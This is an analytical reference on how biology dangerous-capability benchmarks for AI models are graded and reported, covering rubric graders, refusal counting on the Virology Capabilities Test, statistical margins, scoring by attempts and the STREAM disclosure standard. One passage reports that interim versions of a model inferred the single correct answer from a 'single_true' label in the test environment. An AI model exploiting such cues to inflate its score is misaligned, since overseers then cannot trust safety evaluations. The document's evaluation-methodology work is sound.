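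The form of the criteria also affects how well model graders agree with people. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for AI systems that write research reports, measures this agreement with macro F1, which gives equal weight to each possible verdict and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Model graders scored 0.72 to 0.76 when they could only mark a criterion as met or unmet, and 0.53 to 0.57 when they could also give partial credit. The paper concludes that partial credit adds ambiguity without distinguishing better between responses. Part of the drop is expected, because random guessing scores about 0.5 with two equally common verdicts and about 0.33 with three, but the rest still favours yes-or-no criteria.

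Rubrics written for the specific task appear to improve agreement between automatic and human graders more than anything else, according to *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) found that model and human panels grading Thai bar-exam essays were equally stable where the rubric settled the grade. Where the rubric left a point open, one examiner read the answer differently from the other two. A developer who selects the model with the highest agreement will then choose one that sides with the majority, even if the minority has a good case. Specialists in biology also disagree, so the same could easily happen in biological benchmarks.

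### Changing the grader

A developer that replaces its grader between two model reports can change the score without any change in the answers. Suppose that a model's responses really earn 68% of the points. One grader wrongly rejects 5% of the criteria that the responses meet and wrongly accepts 10% of those they don't. It gives a score of

0.68 × 0.95 + 0.32 × 0.10 = 67.8%

A more lenient grader, with error rates of 2% and 25%, gives 74.6%. If all the responses were about equally good, nearly all would fail a 70% pass mark with the first grader and pass it with the second. The first grader's two errors nearly cancel out, but only for a model at this level. It would give 35.5% to a weaker model that really earned 30%.

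The reporting standard STREAM calls for developers to name the grading model, describe the grading process, and state whether they compared the model with other graders. Reed and colleagues applied the standard to OpenAI's o3 report and found that its reporting on long-form biological risk questions at least partly met 8 of 22 applicable criteria, a lower share than its reporting on ProtocolQA. After changing graders, a developer can use the new one to re-score any old responses it has kept.

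### Long answers, familiar answers and contestants as graders

Model graders also have biases that may not affect every contestant equally. *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (2025) lists a tendency to favour longer answers and possibly those from models by the same developer. Research reviewed in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* found that models recognise and favour their own text, and later work linked this to the grader's familiarity with the text. A grader could therefore also favour another company's model if it writes in a similar style.

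Longer responses can score higher even if the grader has no preference for length. A response that recommends ten precautions will meet more criteria than one that recommends three, and unless the rubric penalises bad advice, it loses nothing for the irrelevant ones. In the protein item, mentioning duplicates and a matching buffer earns two points whether or not the model has understood the reading. Fixing this would require deductions or disqualifying errors in the rubric, or a length limit in the question, rather than a better grader.

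The preference for familiar text matters for Reflection's comparison because all three graders were also among the 13 models tested. Two other tested models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, are newer models from the same families as two of the graders. Beam is not related to any of the graders, so if they favoured their own families, this would have lowered Beam's rank. It might also explain some of Kimi K3's 4.5-point lead over Qwen 3.8 Max, which amounts to only about four questions.

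The majority vote limits the effect, since a biased grader can change the result only when the other two disagree. Averaging offers less protection. In one of its agentic biology tests, Reflection has the same three models score each attempt from zero to one and takes the mean. A grader that overrated its own attempts by 0.3 would raise their mean score by 0.1.

Using three graders also reduces random errors. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 97% of the time. If all three make the same mistakes, voting doesn't help. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites evidence that a panel of small models from different families can match human graders more closely than one large model does, which supports Reflection's design. The simplest check would be to have three models from outside the comparison grade the same answers.

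A model can grade a benchmark it also competes in without distorting the results. For *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark of Brazilian university entrance exams, Sabiá-4 wrote the criteria, graded the answers and was one of the 21 models tested. A human check gave a κ of about 0.69 and found no evidence of systematic leniency towards any of five model families. Basing the criteria on official answers probably helped. A grader has less room for preference when deciding whether a response mentions a dilution factor than when deciding which of two essays is better.

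### Realism against repeatability

The case for rubrics is that real research questions seldom have one short answer. A multiple-choice test cannot show whether a model points out a missing control without being asked, or whether it presents a weak result as certain. Of the 453 independent experts who reviewed LifeSciBench, 98.3% agreed that its tasks reflect realistic work. The share who strongly agreed is 86.8% in the paper and 90.4% in the announcement.

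With rubric grading, two evaluators can score the same responses differently. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* makes this point in presenting a different benchmark, which tests the analysis of genetic data. OpenAI generates the data itself, so it knows the correct results and can have a program check the answers. It states that this avoids "model-choice variability and verbosity effects" found in standard rubric grading. These effects would also be reasons for caution about LifeSciBench.

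On LifeSciBench, GPT-Rosalind gained most over GPT-5.5 on criteria about explaining mechanisms (8.6 points), designing experiments (7.9) and critique or validation (7.8). It gained only 0.1 points on criteria that required it to construct something, such as a DNA sequence. Liu and colleagues conclude that models are improving faster at scientific judgement than at exact technical work. This is plausible, but the gains are also largest where a grader has the most freedom to accept a fluent answer, so lenient grading may explain part of the difference. OpenAI developed the benchmark, which Liu and colleagues ask readers to bear in mind, and three of the five models tested are also OpenAI's.

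GPT-Rosalind passed only 14.8% of the tasks that required a number. OpenAI acknowledges that stricter grading may explain some of the gap between tasks with exact answers and other tasks, since a small difference in calculation or formatting can make a response fail. The low pass rate therefore does not show that the model's judgement is better than its arithmetic. To test whether its gains on explanations are real, experts could grade a sample of both models' answers without knowing which model wrote them, and compare answers of similar length. If GPT-Rosalind kept its lead, the improvement would probably reflect better science as well as any difference in writing.

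## The same benchmark in different model reports

A program grades the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) by comparing letters with an answer key, which avoids the problems of rubric grading. The VCT is also one of the few biology tests that several developers use. *Biological weapons development*, a TakeOverBench page that tracks dangerous AI capabilities, uses it for that reason and cites Anthropic's statement that major labs share the test through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Anthropic was still using it in June 2026, according to the changelog of its *Claude Fable 5* (2026). Evaluators have used different questions, formats and ways of counting refusals, which makes VCT scores harder to compare across companies, though they should be among the easiest to compare.

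### Two models, three evaluations

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains two sets of VCT results for the model, one from OpenAI and one from SecureBio. The table compares them with Reflection's result for Beam. "Not stated" means the test's description does not give that detail.

| | OpenAI on Astra | SecureBio on Astra | Reflection on Beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 322, some with images | VCT and VCT-V2, number not stated | 107 text-only questions from VCT-V2 |
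| Format and scoring | Multiple-response, exact match | Not stated, presumably the same | Multiple-response, exact match |
| Attempts | Not stated | Not stated | Three per question, averaged |
| Tools | Not stated | Not stated | None |
| Safeguards | Model trained to refuse, filters not stated | Model trained to refuse, filters off | Model trained to refuse, filters not stated |
| Refusals | Counted as wrong, then as right | Left out | Counted as wrong |
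| Human comparison | 31%, about the 80th-percentile expert | Not stated | 21.1%, experts |
| Score | 55.78% or 63.11% | 57.8% (VCT), 57.7% (VCT-V2) | 52% |

OpenAI's two scores come from the same answers, so the difference between them implies that 7.33% of Astra's responses were refusals. Excluding these, as SecureBio did, gives 55.78 / (100 − 7.33) = 60.2%. This is the figure to compare with SecureBio's 57.8%, although it does not appear in the system card. The gap of 2.4 points could be due to chance, different prompts, a different definition of refusal or the pre-release version that SecureBio tested.

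OpenAI describes the higher score as a conservative upper bound. That makes sense in a safety assessment, where underestimating a model is more dangerous than overestimating it. But the score overestimates what Astra knows, because it counts every refusal as a correct answer, and Astra got about 40% of the other questions wrong.

The reports should also state the number of attempts, which readers currently have to infer from the scores. OpenAI's score of 55.78% on 322 questions is probably an average over several attempts, because a single attempt would give 55.59% for 179 right answers or 55.90% for 180. Similarly, Astra's score of 41.36% on the 108 open-ended ProtocolQA questions corresponds to 44⅔ right answers, which would fit an average of three attempts.

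Some of these scores can be compared:

- **Astra and the experts.** OpenAI's 55.78% and its 31% threshold come from the same test and scoring rule, although each expert answered only questions from their own field.
- **Beam and the other 12 models in Reflection's comparison.** Reflection gave them all the same questions and scored them in the same way.
- **Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in SecureBio's tests.** On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test they scored 65.9% and 66.5%, and on World-Class Biology 61.6% and 67.6%. These scores leave out refusals. OpenAI found that Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of its own tests, so the scores may cover different questions.

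Beam's 52% and Astra's 55.78% are not comparable because they come from different versions of the test and only Astra's questions included images. SecureBio's 57.7% for Astra on VCT-V2 is more comparable to Beam's score, but it excludes refusals and probably includes questions with images.

TakeOverBench lists a score of 48% for Claude Opus 4.5, almost eight points below Astra's lower score. Astra's score changes by about as much depending on how OpenAI counts refusals, so comparing the two models requires knowing how refusals affected Claude's score.

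An outside evaluator that tests models from several companies can avoid many of these problems. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI suggested how to get the best performance from the model, but SecureBio kept control of the method.

### How much of a gap is chance?

Even under identical conditions, a score depends on which questions happen to be in the test. For a share *p* of right answers on *N* questions, the usual 95% margin of error is

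1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *N*)

For Beam's 52% on 107 questions, this gives 1.96 × √(0.52 × 0.48 / 107) = 0.095, or 9.5 points either way. Beam's score on a much larger set of similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 42.5% to 61.5%. GLM-5.2's score of 56.4%, the highest in the comparison, is well within that range. The margin for Astra's 55.78% on 322 questions is 5.4 points.

Treating all 321 attempts from three runs of the 107 questions as independent would reduce Beam's margin of error to 5.5 points, but a model that gets a question right once will often get it right again. The true margin is between 5.5 and 9.5 points, and closer to 9.5 the more consistent the model is across runs.

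When two models answer the same questions, part of the uncertainty cancels out, because an unusually easy set helps both. The comparison then depends on the questions that only one of them got right. GLM-5.2's lead of 4.4 points over Beam amounts to about five questions. Even if those five were the only questions on which the models differed, one of two equally good models would get all five right, and the other none, one time in 16. If GLM-5.2 alone answered ten questions correctly and Beam alone answered five, the evidence for a real difference would be weaker.

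### Average, majority vote or best attempt

A developer who runs a test several times can average the attempts, take the most common answer or count a question as solved if any attempt succeeds. If a model has a probability *p* of answering a question correctly and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 50% chance of being right, best-of-three scoring gives 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%. If that chance is *p*, the probability that at least two of three attempts are right is *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

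| Chance per attempt | Average | Majority of three | Best of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 10.4% | 48.8% |
| 40% | 40% | 35.2% | 78.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 87.5% |
| 60% | 60% | 64.8% | 93.6% |
| 80% | 80% | 89.6% | 99.2% |

Taking a majority vote over several attempts raises the score of a model that is usually right and lowers the score of one that is usually wrong. Counting only the best attempt always raises the score, but it also raises the score expected from guessing. Three random guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 57.8% of the time.

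These figures apply to a single question. A model that averages 50% over a whole test might have an even chance on every question, or it might always get the same half right and the other half wrong. Its best-of-three score would be 87.5% in the first case and 50% in the second, so readers can't calculate that score from the average alone.

A model's rank can depend on whether its attempts are averaged or only the best one is counted. In the agentic biology test that three model graders scored from zero to one, Beam averaged 27.9% and ranked eleventh of 13. When only the best attempt at each task counted, it scored 51.6% and ranked fifth. The *Beam Model Technical Report* attributes the gap to Beam producing relatively good solutions on some attempts but not on others.

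For multiple-response questions, a developer must also decide whether to count votes for complete answers or for individual statements. Suppose that A, B and C are the correct statements and three attempts select AB, AC and BC. A vote on complete answers produces a three-way tie between wrong answers. But each correct statement has two votes out of three, so a vote on individual statements produces ABC and earns full credit.

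Developers also choose how much reasoning to allow. Reflection used the highest setting for every model, while OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) shows how performance changes across settings. A range of scores is more informative, but to compare it with another company's single score, a reader must know which setting that company used. The system card's scores for older models come from recent versions of those models, so they may differ slightly from the scores OpenAI published at launch.

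### The 2025 audit

Reed and colleagues audited three reports, which covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reports came out in spring 2025 and were among the most detailed at the time, so the audit probably gives too favourable a picture of the industry.

For each chemical or biological benchmark, two analysts independently judged whether the report met each criterion fully, partly or not at all. Only one analyst made the initial assessment of the Gemini report. All three researchers then discussed the disagreements and settled the few that remained by majority vote. They also sent their findings to the companies for comment. The three had helped to write STREAM. The standard did not exist when the reports came out, so a low result does not mean that a developer ignored it.

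Of the 23 criteria, 16 were partly met by at least one report and eight were fully met by at least one. These totals use the best result for each criterion from any report, and no single evaluation came close to them. The o3 report's result for ProtocolQA was 11 of 20. The highest result for any evaluation was 11 of 23 in the Claude report and five of 19 in the Gemini report.

No report met the other seven criteria. None gave example questions, fully described how the developer had tried to get the model's best performance, or stated a concrete result that would have changed the conclusion.

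All three reports included the Virology Capabilities Test and ProtocolQA, but not in the same form.

| Report | VCT | ProtocolQA | Human scores for VCT | Confidence intervals for VCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Early version, single-answer | Open-ended | Yes | No |
| Claude Opus 4 | Multiple-response | LAB-Bench version | Yes | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Early version, single-answer | LAB-Bench version | No | Yes |

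The most comparable VCT scores are in the o3 and Gemini reports. For ProtocolQA, they are in the Claude and Gemini reports, assuming both companies kept LAB-Bench's multiple-choice format. The o3 and Claude reports have no directly comparable scores on either test.

The number of criteria a report meets is only a rough guide to its usefulness, because every criterion counts equally. A report could meet most of them and still leave out the answer format, which readers need to compare its score with any other. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people could disagree with some of their judgements.

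### Has reporting improved?

Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, but they did not measure this. Some later reports support that impression. OpenAI tested Astra with the multiple-response version that SecureBio recommends, explained the scoring rule, gave the source of its expert threshold and published the VCT score under two methods of counting refusals. Reflection stated the release date of the question set, the number of attempts, the length limit and the formula for the score.

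In its text on Astra's VCT result, OpenAI does not mention tools, the number of attempts or a margin of error, although it gives 95% confidence intervals for some of its jailbreak-resistance tests. Reflection did not count refusals separately on the VCT.

The improvement also seems uneven across companies. In November 2025, Google published a separate safety document, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*, whose scope includes chemical and biological risks. But the blogger thezvi complained in *Claude Opus 4.5* that Google had described tests of Gemini 3 Pro without giving the results. In the same post, thezvi praised Anthropic's 150-page report on Claude Opus 4.5 for including capability assessments, but complained that Anthropic also withheld several results.

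### A study that warned against comparison

Anthropic's BioMysteryBench gives an AI agent an anonymised biological dataset and a difficult question about it. In *Scientific Agents*, Kassis (2026) used it to test whether long instructions describing a scientific profession help an agent based on Gemini 3.8 Flash. The agent solved 56.7% of the problems with a one-sentence prompt and 46.7% with the long instructions.

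Kassis says these scores are not comparable with published ones because he chose the problems and wrote the scoring rules himself. He selected 60 problems with manageable file sizes and answers that a program could check, and preferred those marked as solvable by humans. He based his rules on the benchmark's own rubrics, but a program applied them, not a person or model.

The limits on each attempt probably affected the scores even more. An attempt that reached 600,000 tokens or 35 minutes before giving an answer scored zero. This happened in 61 of 180 attempts with the short prompt and 88 of 180 with the long instructions. In the first of three runs with either prompt, the agent solved about 88% of the problems it finished within the limits. A study with looser limits could therefore report a much higher score for the same model, although the unfinished problems may have been harder.

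The comparison between the two prompts is still valid because the problems, rules and limits were the same. The long instructions lowered the score by 11.7 points in the first run and 18.3 in the second, but made no difference in the third. The average difference of 10 points has a 95% interval from 3.3 to 16.7. Kassis calculated the interval from each problem's average over the three runs, so that repeated attempts at a problem don't count as separate problems.

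Technical failures can also look like differences in ability. In the same study, the connection to the model often failed on SuperGPQA, a set of difficult exam questions. On the first pass, the model answered 54.0% of the questions correctly with the short prompt and 71.6% with the long instructions. After Kassis retried the failed requests, the scores were 71.4% and 72.2%. An evaluator who had counted the failures as wrong answers would have credited the long instructions with a large benefit that had nothing to do with scientific ability.

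### When the format changes a threshold judgement

A difference in format matters most when it could move a score across the threshold. On the two versions of the VCT, o3 scored 59% and 44%. Both scores are above 31%, so the format would not change a judgement based on that threshold, but it would change one based on a threshold of 50%.

OpenAI uses four tests to judge whether Astra reaches its High threshold for biology. The table shows how the scores depend on the treatment of refusals. The third column uses the same calculation as the 60.2% above.

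| Test | Refusals wrong | Refusals left out | Refusals right | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 55.8% | 60.2% | 63.1% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 41.4% | 43.1% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 63.3% | 86.4% | 90.0% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.4% | 57.0% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

The tacit knowledge test is the only one where the treatment of refusals changes whether Astra reaches the threshold. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly and refused 16, so it needed ten more correct answers to reach the threshold of 48. Guessing blindly on the refused questions would have added only about four, but at its accuracy on the questions it answered, Astra would have got about 14 of them right. OpenAI's conclusion that the model is above the threshold is therefore plausible.

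The comparison with experts also depends on which baseline is used. OpenAI's 80% threshold on this test is the score experts get when their most common answer to each question is taken as their joint answer. An earlier OpenAI model card reports a score of 63% for the 80th-percentile expert, which Astra would narrowly beat even with refusals counted as wrong.

On ProtocolQA, how refusals are treated makes no difference, but the answer format probably does. Since o1-preview already beat the experts on the multiple-choice version, Astra very likely would too. On the open-ended version, Astra remains below the threshold. That version is harder and more relevant for judging what a model could do for a novice, because a novice would not have a list of possible fixes that includes the right one.

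OpenAI has also changed its name for the 54% threshold, from the "consensus" of the experts in the 2025 gpt-oss model card to the 80th-percentile expert in the Astra card. The median expert scored 42%. Astra's score is just below that if refusals count as wrong and above it if they count as right.

OpenAI treats Astra as High because it scored above the threshold on three of the four tests. Without the adjustment for refusals, it would have done so on only two. That might not have changed the decision, which OpenAI describes as precautionary, but OpenAI does not state how many tests a model must pass to be rated High.

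Small details of a format can also bring a score closer to a threshold. In a test for OpenAI's higher Critical level, a model had to find the one protein design out of five that binds to its target, but was not told that there was only one. OpenAI found that some interim versions of Astra had inferred this from a label in the test environment that included "single_true". If only the exact selection earns credit, a random guess is right 3% of the time when it can include any number of designs, but 20% of the time when it is limited to one design. The threshold was 30%. Astra itself scored 0%, and OpenAI is retiring the test.

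Anthropic now relies less on fixed thresholds, according to *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, a third-party summary of its Claude Mythos Preview report. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 instead concludes that the model does not advance capabilities beyond the company's most capable model. Such comparisons between models also depend on the answer format. On the single-answer VCT, for example, a comparison would have suggested that o3 was no advance over o1.

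## What evaluators should document

Readers can compare two scores only if they know how each was produced, and many model reports leave that out. STREAM, the standard Reed and colleagues used in their audit of three reports, lists what developers should disclose about a chemical or biological benchmark. McCaslin and colleagues, from organisations including METR, SecureBio, GovAI and Stanford, proposed it in 2025. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, also built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), one of the benchmarks STREAM applies to.

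### STREAM's six groups

| Group | Criteria | What the report should explain |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | What the test measures, which results would show or exclude a dangerous capability, and an example item |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The items, answer format, answer key and graders |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The model version, active safeguards and attempts to get the best performance |
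| Model performance | 3 | Scores, uncertainty, number of runs and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | The human comparison, or the reason for not having one |
| Results interpretation | 5 | Conclusions, what would have changed them, expected progress, time for review and disagreements |

Not all 28 criteria apply to every test. Three apply only to tests with human graders, three only to tests with model graders, three only to tests with a human baseline, and two only to tests without one. A multiple-choice test with a human baseline therefore has 20 applicable criteria, and a written test with a model grader and a human baseline has 23. This is presumably why the totals in the audit ranged from 19 to 23.

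Each criterion has a minimum, worth half a point, and most require further information for the full point. For uncertainty, for example, the minimum is a confidence interval or a similar measure, and adding the number of runs earns the full point. A report that gives only the number of runs earns nothing, because extra information does not make up for a missing minimum.

The information must also be in the model report itself, because McCaslin and colleagues want readers to have all the evidence in one place. A report gets no credit for a human baseline that appears only in the benchmark's original paper. They consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion.

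### Items, formats and graders

The second group covers most of what this reference has shown to affect scores. A report must state how many items the model answered. If the evaluator used only part of a test, the report earns full credit only if it also gives the total number of items in the test and explains how the evaluator chose among them. Choosing unusually difficult items would lower every model's score, and a reader who did not know about the selection would underestimate the models.

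A developer meets the minimum by naming the answer format. For full credit, the developer must also explain any scoring detail that readers could not guess and that could affect the result, such as unequal weights. The word "accuracy" is not enough if it could mean either exact match or a more lenient rule. If a test has single-answer and multiple-response versions, the developer must state which one was used.

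Developers who use someone else's benchmark must also disclose and briefly justify any departure from its recommended method. Such changes are allowed and can make a test more valuable if readers know about them. McCaslin and colleagues give OpenAI's open-ended version of ProtocolQA as an example. Calling a new format harder would not be an adequate justification. McCaslin and colleagues report that some test designers have found multiple-response questions harder than open-ended ones, where good writing can make up for limited knowledge.

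The minimum information a report must include about the answer key or rubric depends on where the test comes from. If the developer uses a public benchmark unchanged, the report only needs to name the benchmark and its designers' institution. Otherwise, it must give the qualifications and affiliation of the people who wrote the key. For full credit, the report must also describe quality control, for example whether independent experts checked the answers, and what happened to ambiguous questions.

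The requirements for written answers depend on whether people or models grade them.

| | Human graders | Model graders |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Minimum: qualifications and affiliation. Full credit: number and recruitment | Minimum: the base model. Full credit: fine-tuning or other changes |
| Process | Minimum: instructions, and whether graders knew who wrote the answers. Full credit: graders per item and how they settled disagreements | Minimum: rubric and instructions. Full credit: an example prompt, and how the evaluator combined repeated gradings |
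| Agreement | Minimum: whether agreement was high. Full credit: a statistic | Minimum: whether anyone checked the grader against experts or another model. Full credit: a statistic, and whether the check covered the whole test |

A developer who did not check the model grader can still earn full credit on the criterion about grader checks by briefly explaining why. That is reasonable for a disclosure standard, but a reader who sees only the total score could mistake an unchecked grader for a reliable one.

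In STREAM's invented example of good reporting, three experts grade 192 of 1,920 responses, and their grades have a correlation of about 0.8 with the model grader's. As with LifeSciBench, the correlation alone would not show whether the model grader is consistently generous. Reporting the average difference between the experts' scores and the model grader's would show this.

### What official guidance recommends

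NIST's AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for automated benchmark evaluations, is still an initial public draft, released on 30 January 2026. It covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. It applies to evaluations of language models in general, not just those in chemistry and biology.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the NIST draft and gives outside evaluators more specific advice. The network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. Its guidance was published in July and still linked to the NIST draft rather than a final version.

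The network tells evaluators to document the format of a benchmark's items and how responses are graded. It says evaluators should always use the same criteria, rubrics and graders for all the models they compare. The prompts and settings used to generate responses may differ if the aim is to measure each model's best performance, since a prompt that suits one model may not suit another.

Evaluators may reasonably adjust a prompt or rubric during an evaluation, but a single description of the prompt may then not cover every row of a results table. The network therefore wants them to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Otherwise, an evaluator who rewrites a prompt five times for a new model and never for an older one could present the extra effort as progress.

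The International Network's guidance is stricter than STREAM on automated grading. It tells evaluators to check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample, while STREAM accepts an explanation for not doing so. It also warns that automation can lead evaluators to measure what is easy to score automatically instead of what they wanted to know. But it does not cover how to interpret the results, so it is less useful than STREAM for connecting a score to a safety decision.

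The network also points to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code is voluntary, but it requires developers who sign it to show that their evaluations are reproducible and valid, both within the test and in relation to real conditions. A developer could hardly show that a result is reproducible without recording its format and scoring rule.

In August 2026, NIST invited comments on another draft of related guidance, AI 200-2, from evaluators and people who use their reports. In a separate publication, AI 800-3, NIST applies its statistical models to results from 22 language models on three general benchmarks and finds that the statistical models often measure uncertainty more precisely than current methods. Statistical models of this kind use the result for each item, so evaluators need to keep those results even if they publish only a percentage.

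### How much is missing from public records

In *Evaluation Cards*, Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined how much information accompanies published scores. They combined data from leaderboards, evaluation software and contributors into a database of 101,843 results (101,955 in the paper's main text) for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Their software then checked which fields were missing.

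For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the database lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. It lacked the maximum response length for 95.6% of them and the temperature, which controls how random a model's responses are, for 93.9%. Where developers and outsiders had both reported results for the same model on the same benchmark, outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average and developers supplied none.

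The benchmarks themselves also had little documentation. The median benchmark had information for three of the 28 fields that Ghosh and colleagues looked for (10.7%). The database always included the score but seldom the information needed to interpret it.

These figures probably overstate how much developers leave out, because a setting can be missing from the database when nobody transferred it from the original report. For instance, Reflection states its limit of 65,536 tokens in the text of its report, but a leaderboard that copied only Beam's score would not show it. Readers who find the score on the leaderboard still don't see the setting, which is a reason to print the most important details beside the result.

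Comparing a score with an independent result could sometimes reveal an unusual method, but 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold. Ghosh and colleagues did not adjust this threshold for sampling error, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Two careful evaluators could easily differ by that much on a test with about 100 questions. The 181 cases are also a tiny part of the database and probably unrepresentative of it.

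### A record for each benchmark

STREAM has no separate criteria for the chance level, answer extraction or failed runs, although its general requirement to explain important scoring details could cover them. The record below adds these three items to STREAM's criteria on format and scoring, and is short enough to print beside each benchmark result.

| Field | What to state | Reason |
|---|---|---|
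| Version and subset | Release date, items used, total items and method of selection | Different items can change the score |
| Exact format | Number of options, how many the model may choose, room for reasoning and any departure from the usual method | o3 scored 59% on one version of the VCT and 44% on another |
| Chance level | Expected score from random guessing | A score of 30% can be close to guessing or far above it |
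| Credit rule | Exact match or partial credit, weights, penalties and pass mark | The same student answers scored 36% or 72% |
| Extraction rule | How software finds the answer, and any corrections | A stray symbol can make a correct answer count as missing |
| Abstentions and refusals | A separate count of each, and how they affect the score | Not knowing is different from not being willing to answer |
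| Failed runs | Number of cut-off, timed-out or failed attempts, and how they affect the score | Technical faults can look like ignorance |
| Grader | Who or what graded, and agreement with experts, including the average difference | A lenient grader raises scores without better answers |
| Combination of attempts | Number of attempts, and whether the score is an average, a majority vote or the best attempt | The best of three can turn 50% into 87.5% |
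| Uncertainty | A margin of error, and whether it covers the choice of questions or only repeated runs | Small gaps between models may be due to chance |
| Baseline | Who took the test, how many people, which statistic, and their format and scoring rule | Choosing an answer is usually easier than writing one |

The baseline field is stricter than STREAM, which requires developers to disclose differences between the human and AI tests but allows those differences. If a human baseline comes from a different format, the evaluator should leave this field empty and mention the baseline in a note, because readers are likely to compare human and model scores that appear side by side, even when a footnote advises against it.

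The record omits the model version, safeguards, tools and reasoning settings. These affect a score just as much, but they are often the same for all the tests in a report. STREAM's template has a shared section for such details, so the developer can state them once and note any exceptions.

### The record for Beam's virology score

The *Beam Model Technical Report* is a good test of the record because it is more detailed than most. The table lists what Reflection states about Beam's 52% on the VCT.

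| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version and subset | VCT-V2, released on 24 July 2026; all 107 text-only questions out of 279, because the other 172 require images |
| Exact format | Multiple-response, as recommended, with four to ten statements per question; no tools or worked examples |
| Chance level | Not stated |
| Credit rule | Exact match, no partial credit, equal weight for each question |
| Extraction rule | Software reads the letters after "ANSWER:" and first removes any stray dollar sign |
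| Abstentions and refusals | Refusals count as wrong; number not stated; abstentions not mentioned |
| Failed runs | Responses cut off before an answer count as wrong; number not stated |
| Grader | Not applicable, since software compares the letters |
| Combination of attempts | Average of all attempts from three runs |
| Uncertainty | Not stated |
| Baseline | Experts scored 21.1% on the text-only questions; number of experts, statistic and test conditions not stated |

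Readers can partly fill two of the gaps, the chance level and the margin of error. A random guess has at most a 6.7% chance of being right, the figure for a question with four statements, so guessing cannot explain much of Beam's score. Calculating the exact chance level would require knowing how many questions have each number of statements. The margin of error, as calculated earlier, is roughly plus or minus nine points. Under STREAM, Reflection would get no credit for reporting uncertainty here, because it gives the number of runs but no interval.

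The missing refusal count is more serious because readers cannot calculate it, and it could change Beam's rank. Beam's 52% corresponds to 167 correct answers in 321 attempts. On World-Class Biology, Beam refused 4.9% of the time. The same rate on the VCT would mean about 16 refusals, and excluding them would raise Beam's score to 54.8%. With 25 refusals (7.8%), Beam would score 56.4% on the remaining attempts, matching the raw score of the leading model, GLM-5.2.

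A refusal rate of 7.8% is plausible for Beam. GPT-6 Astra refused about 7% of the time in OpenAI's run of the VCT, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* shows that Beam is relatively cautious. On BioTIER, Beam refused 64.6% of the high-risk requests, while ten of the other 12 models, including GLM-5.2, refused 35.9% or fewer. Counting refusals as wrong therefore probably lowers Beam's score more than it lowers most competitors' scores. However, the VCT leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so Beam may have refused very few of its questions. Reporting Beam's refusal rate on the VCT would settle the question.

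The gaps in the description of the expert baseline matter less for the conclusion, because Beam leads the experts by 31 points and no detail about their recruitment is likely to reverse this. Such details would matter for a model that scored 25%. One missing detail is whether the experts answered only questions matched to their expertise. Reflection states this for two related tests but not for the VCT, so a reader cannot be sure that the new version kept this practice from the original.

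### Security and cost

Publishing details about dangerous-capability tests could help people who want to misuse a model, or allow test questions to end up in training data. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* therefore divides information into three tiers. Developers can usually publish their main findings, analysis methods and results on public benchmarks. The forum reserves in-depth evaluation methods and fully specified threat models for trusted networks, and it reserves specific vulnerabilities and private datasets for private disclosure. The tier for some information depends on what the evaluation finds.

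Almost nothing in the record above needs to be secret. Knowing that the VCT uses exact-match scoring, or that a model refused 16 times, does not help anyone handle a virus. A developer that withheld the answer format as an "in-depth evaluation method" would protect very little and make the published percentage almost meaningless.

Example questions and rubrics are harder to publish safely. STREAM allows developers to redact an example as long as readers can still see how complex the task is. For other sensitive details, McCaslin and colleagues propose third-party attestation. The developer gives the information to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and includes that body's statement in the model report. Developers who do this lose no credit for leaving the details out.

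Attestation works best for questions that an outsider can answer on the reader's behalf, such as whether a secret rubric is scientifically sound. It cannot replace the record, because readers who know only that an institute found the scoring appropriate still cannot judge whether 59% and 44% are comparable. The value of attestation also depends on what the institute checked and how much time it had.

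The International Network recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce the risk of leaks. Evaluators can still publish one harmless question with little effect on scores. If SecureBio released one of the 107 text-only questions and removed it from the test, no model's score would change by more than one percentage point.

Reporting also takes time, often just before a commercial release. McCaslin and colleagues tried to limit STREAM to information that a careful evaluator already has. They found that a few sentences are enough for many criteria, and provide a three-page template. Outside evaluators can fill in the parts they know best. Ghosh and colleagues are less optimistic about forms, which have not been widely adopted, and prefer software that collects the information from existing sources. Such software can reduce copying, but it can't supply the number of refusals if nobody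 counted them.

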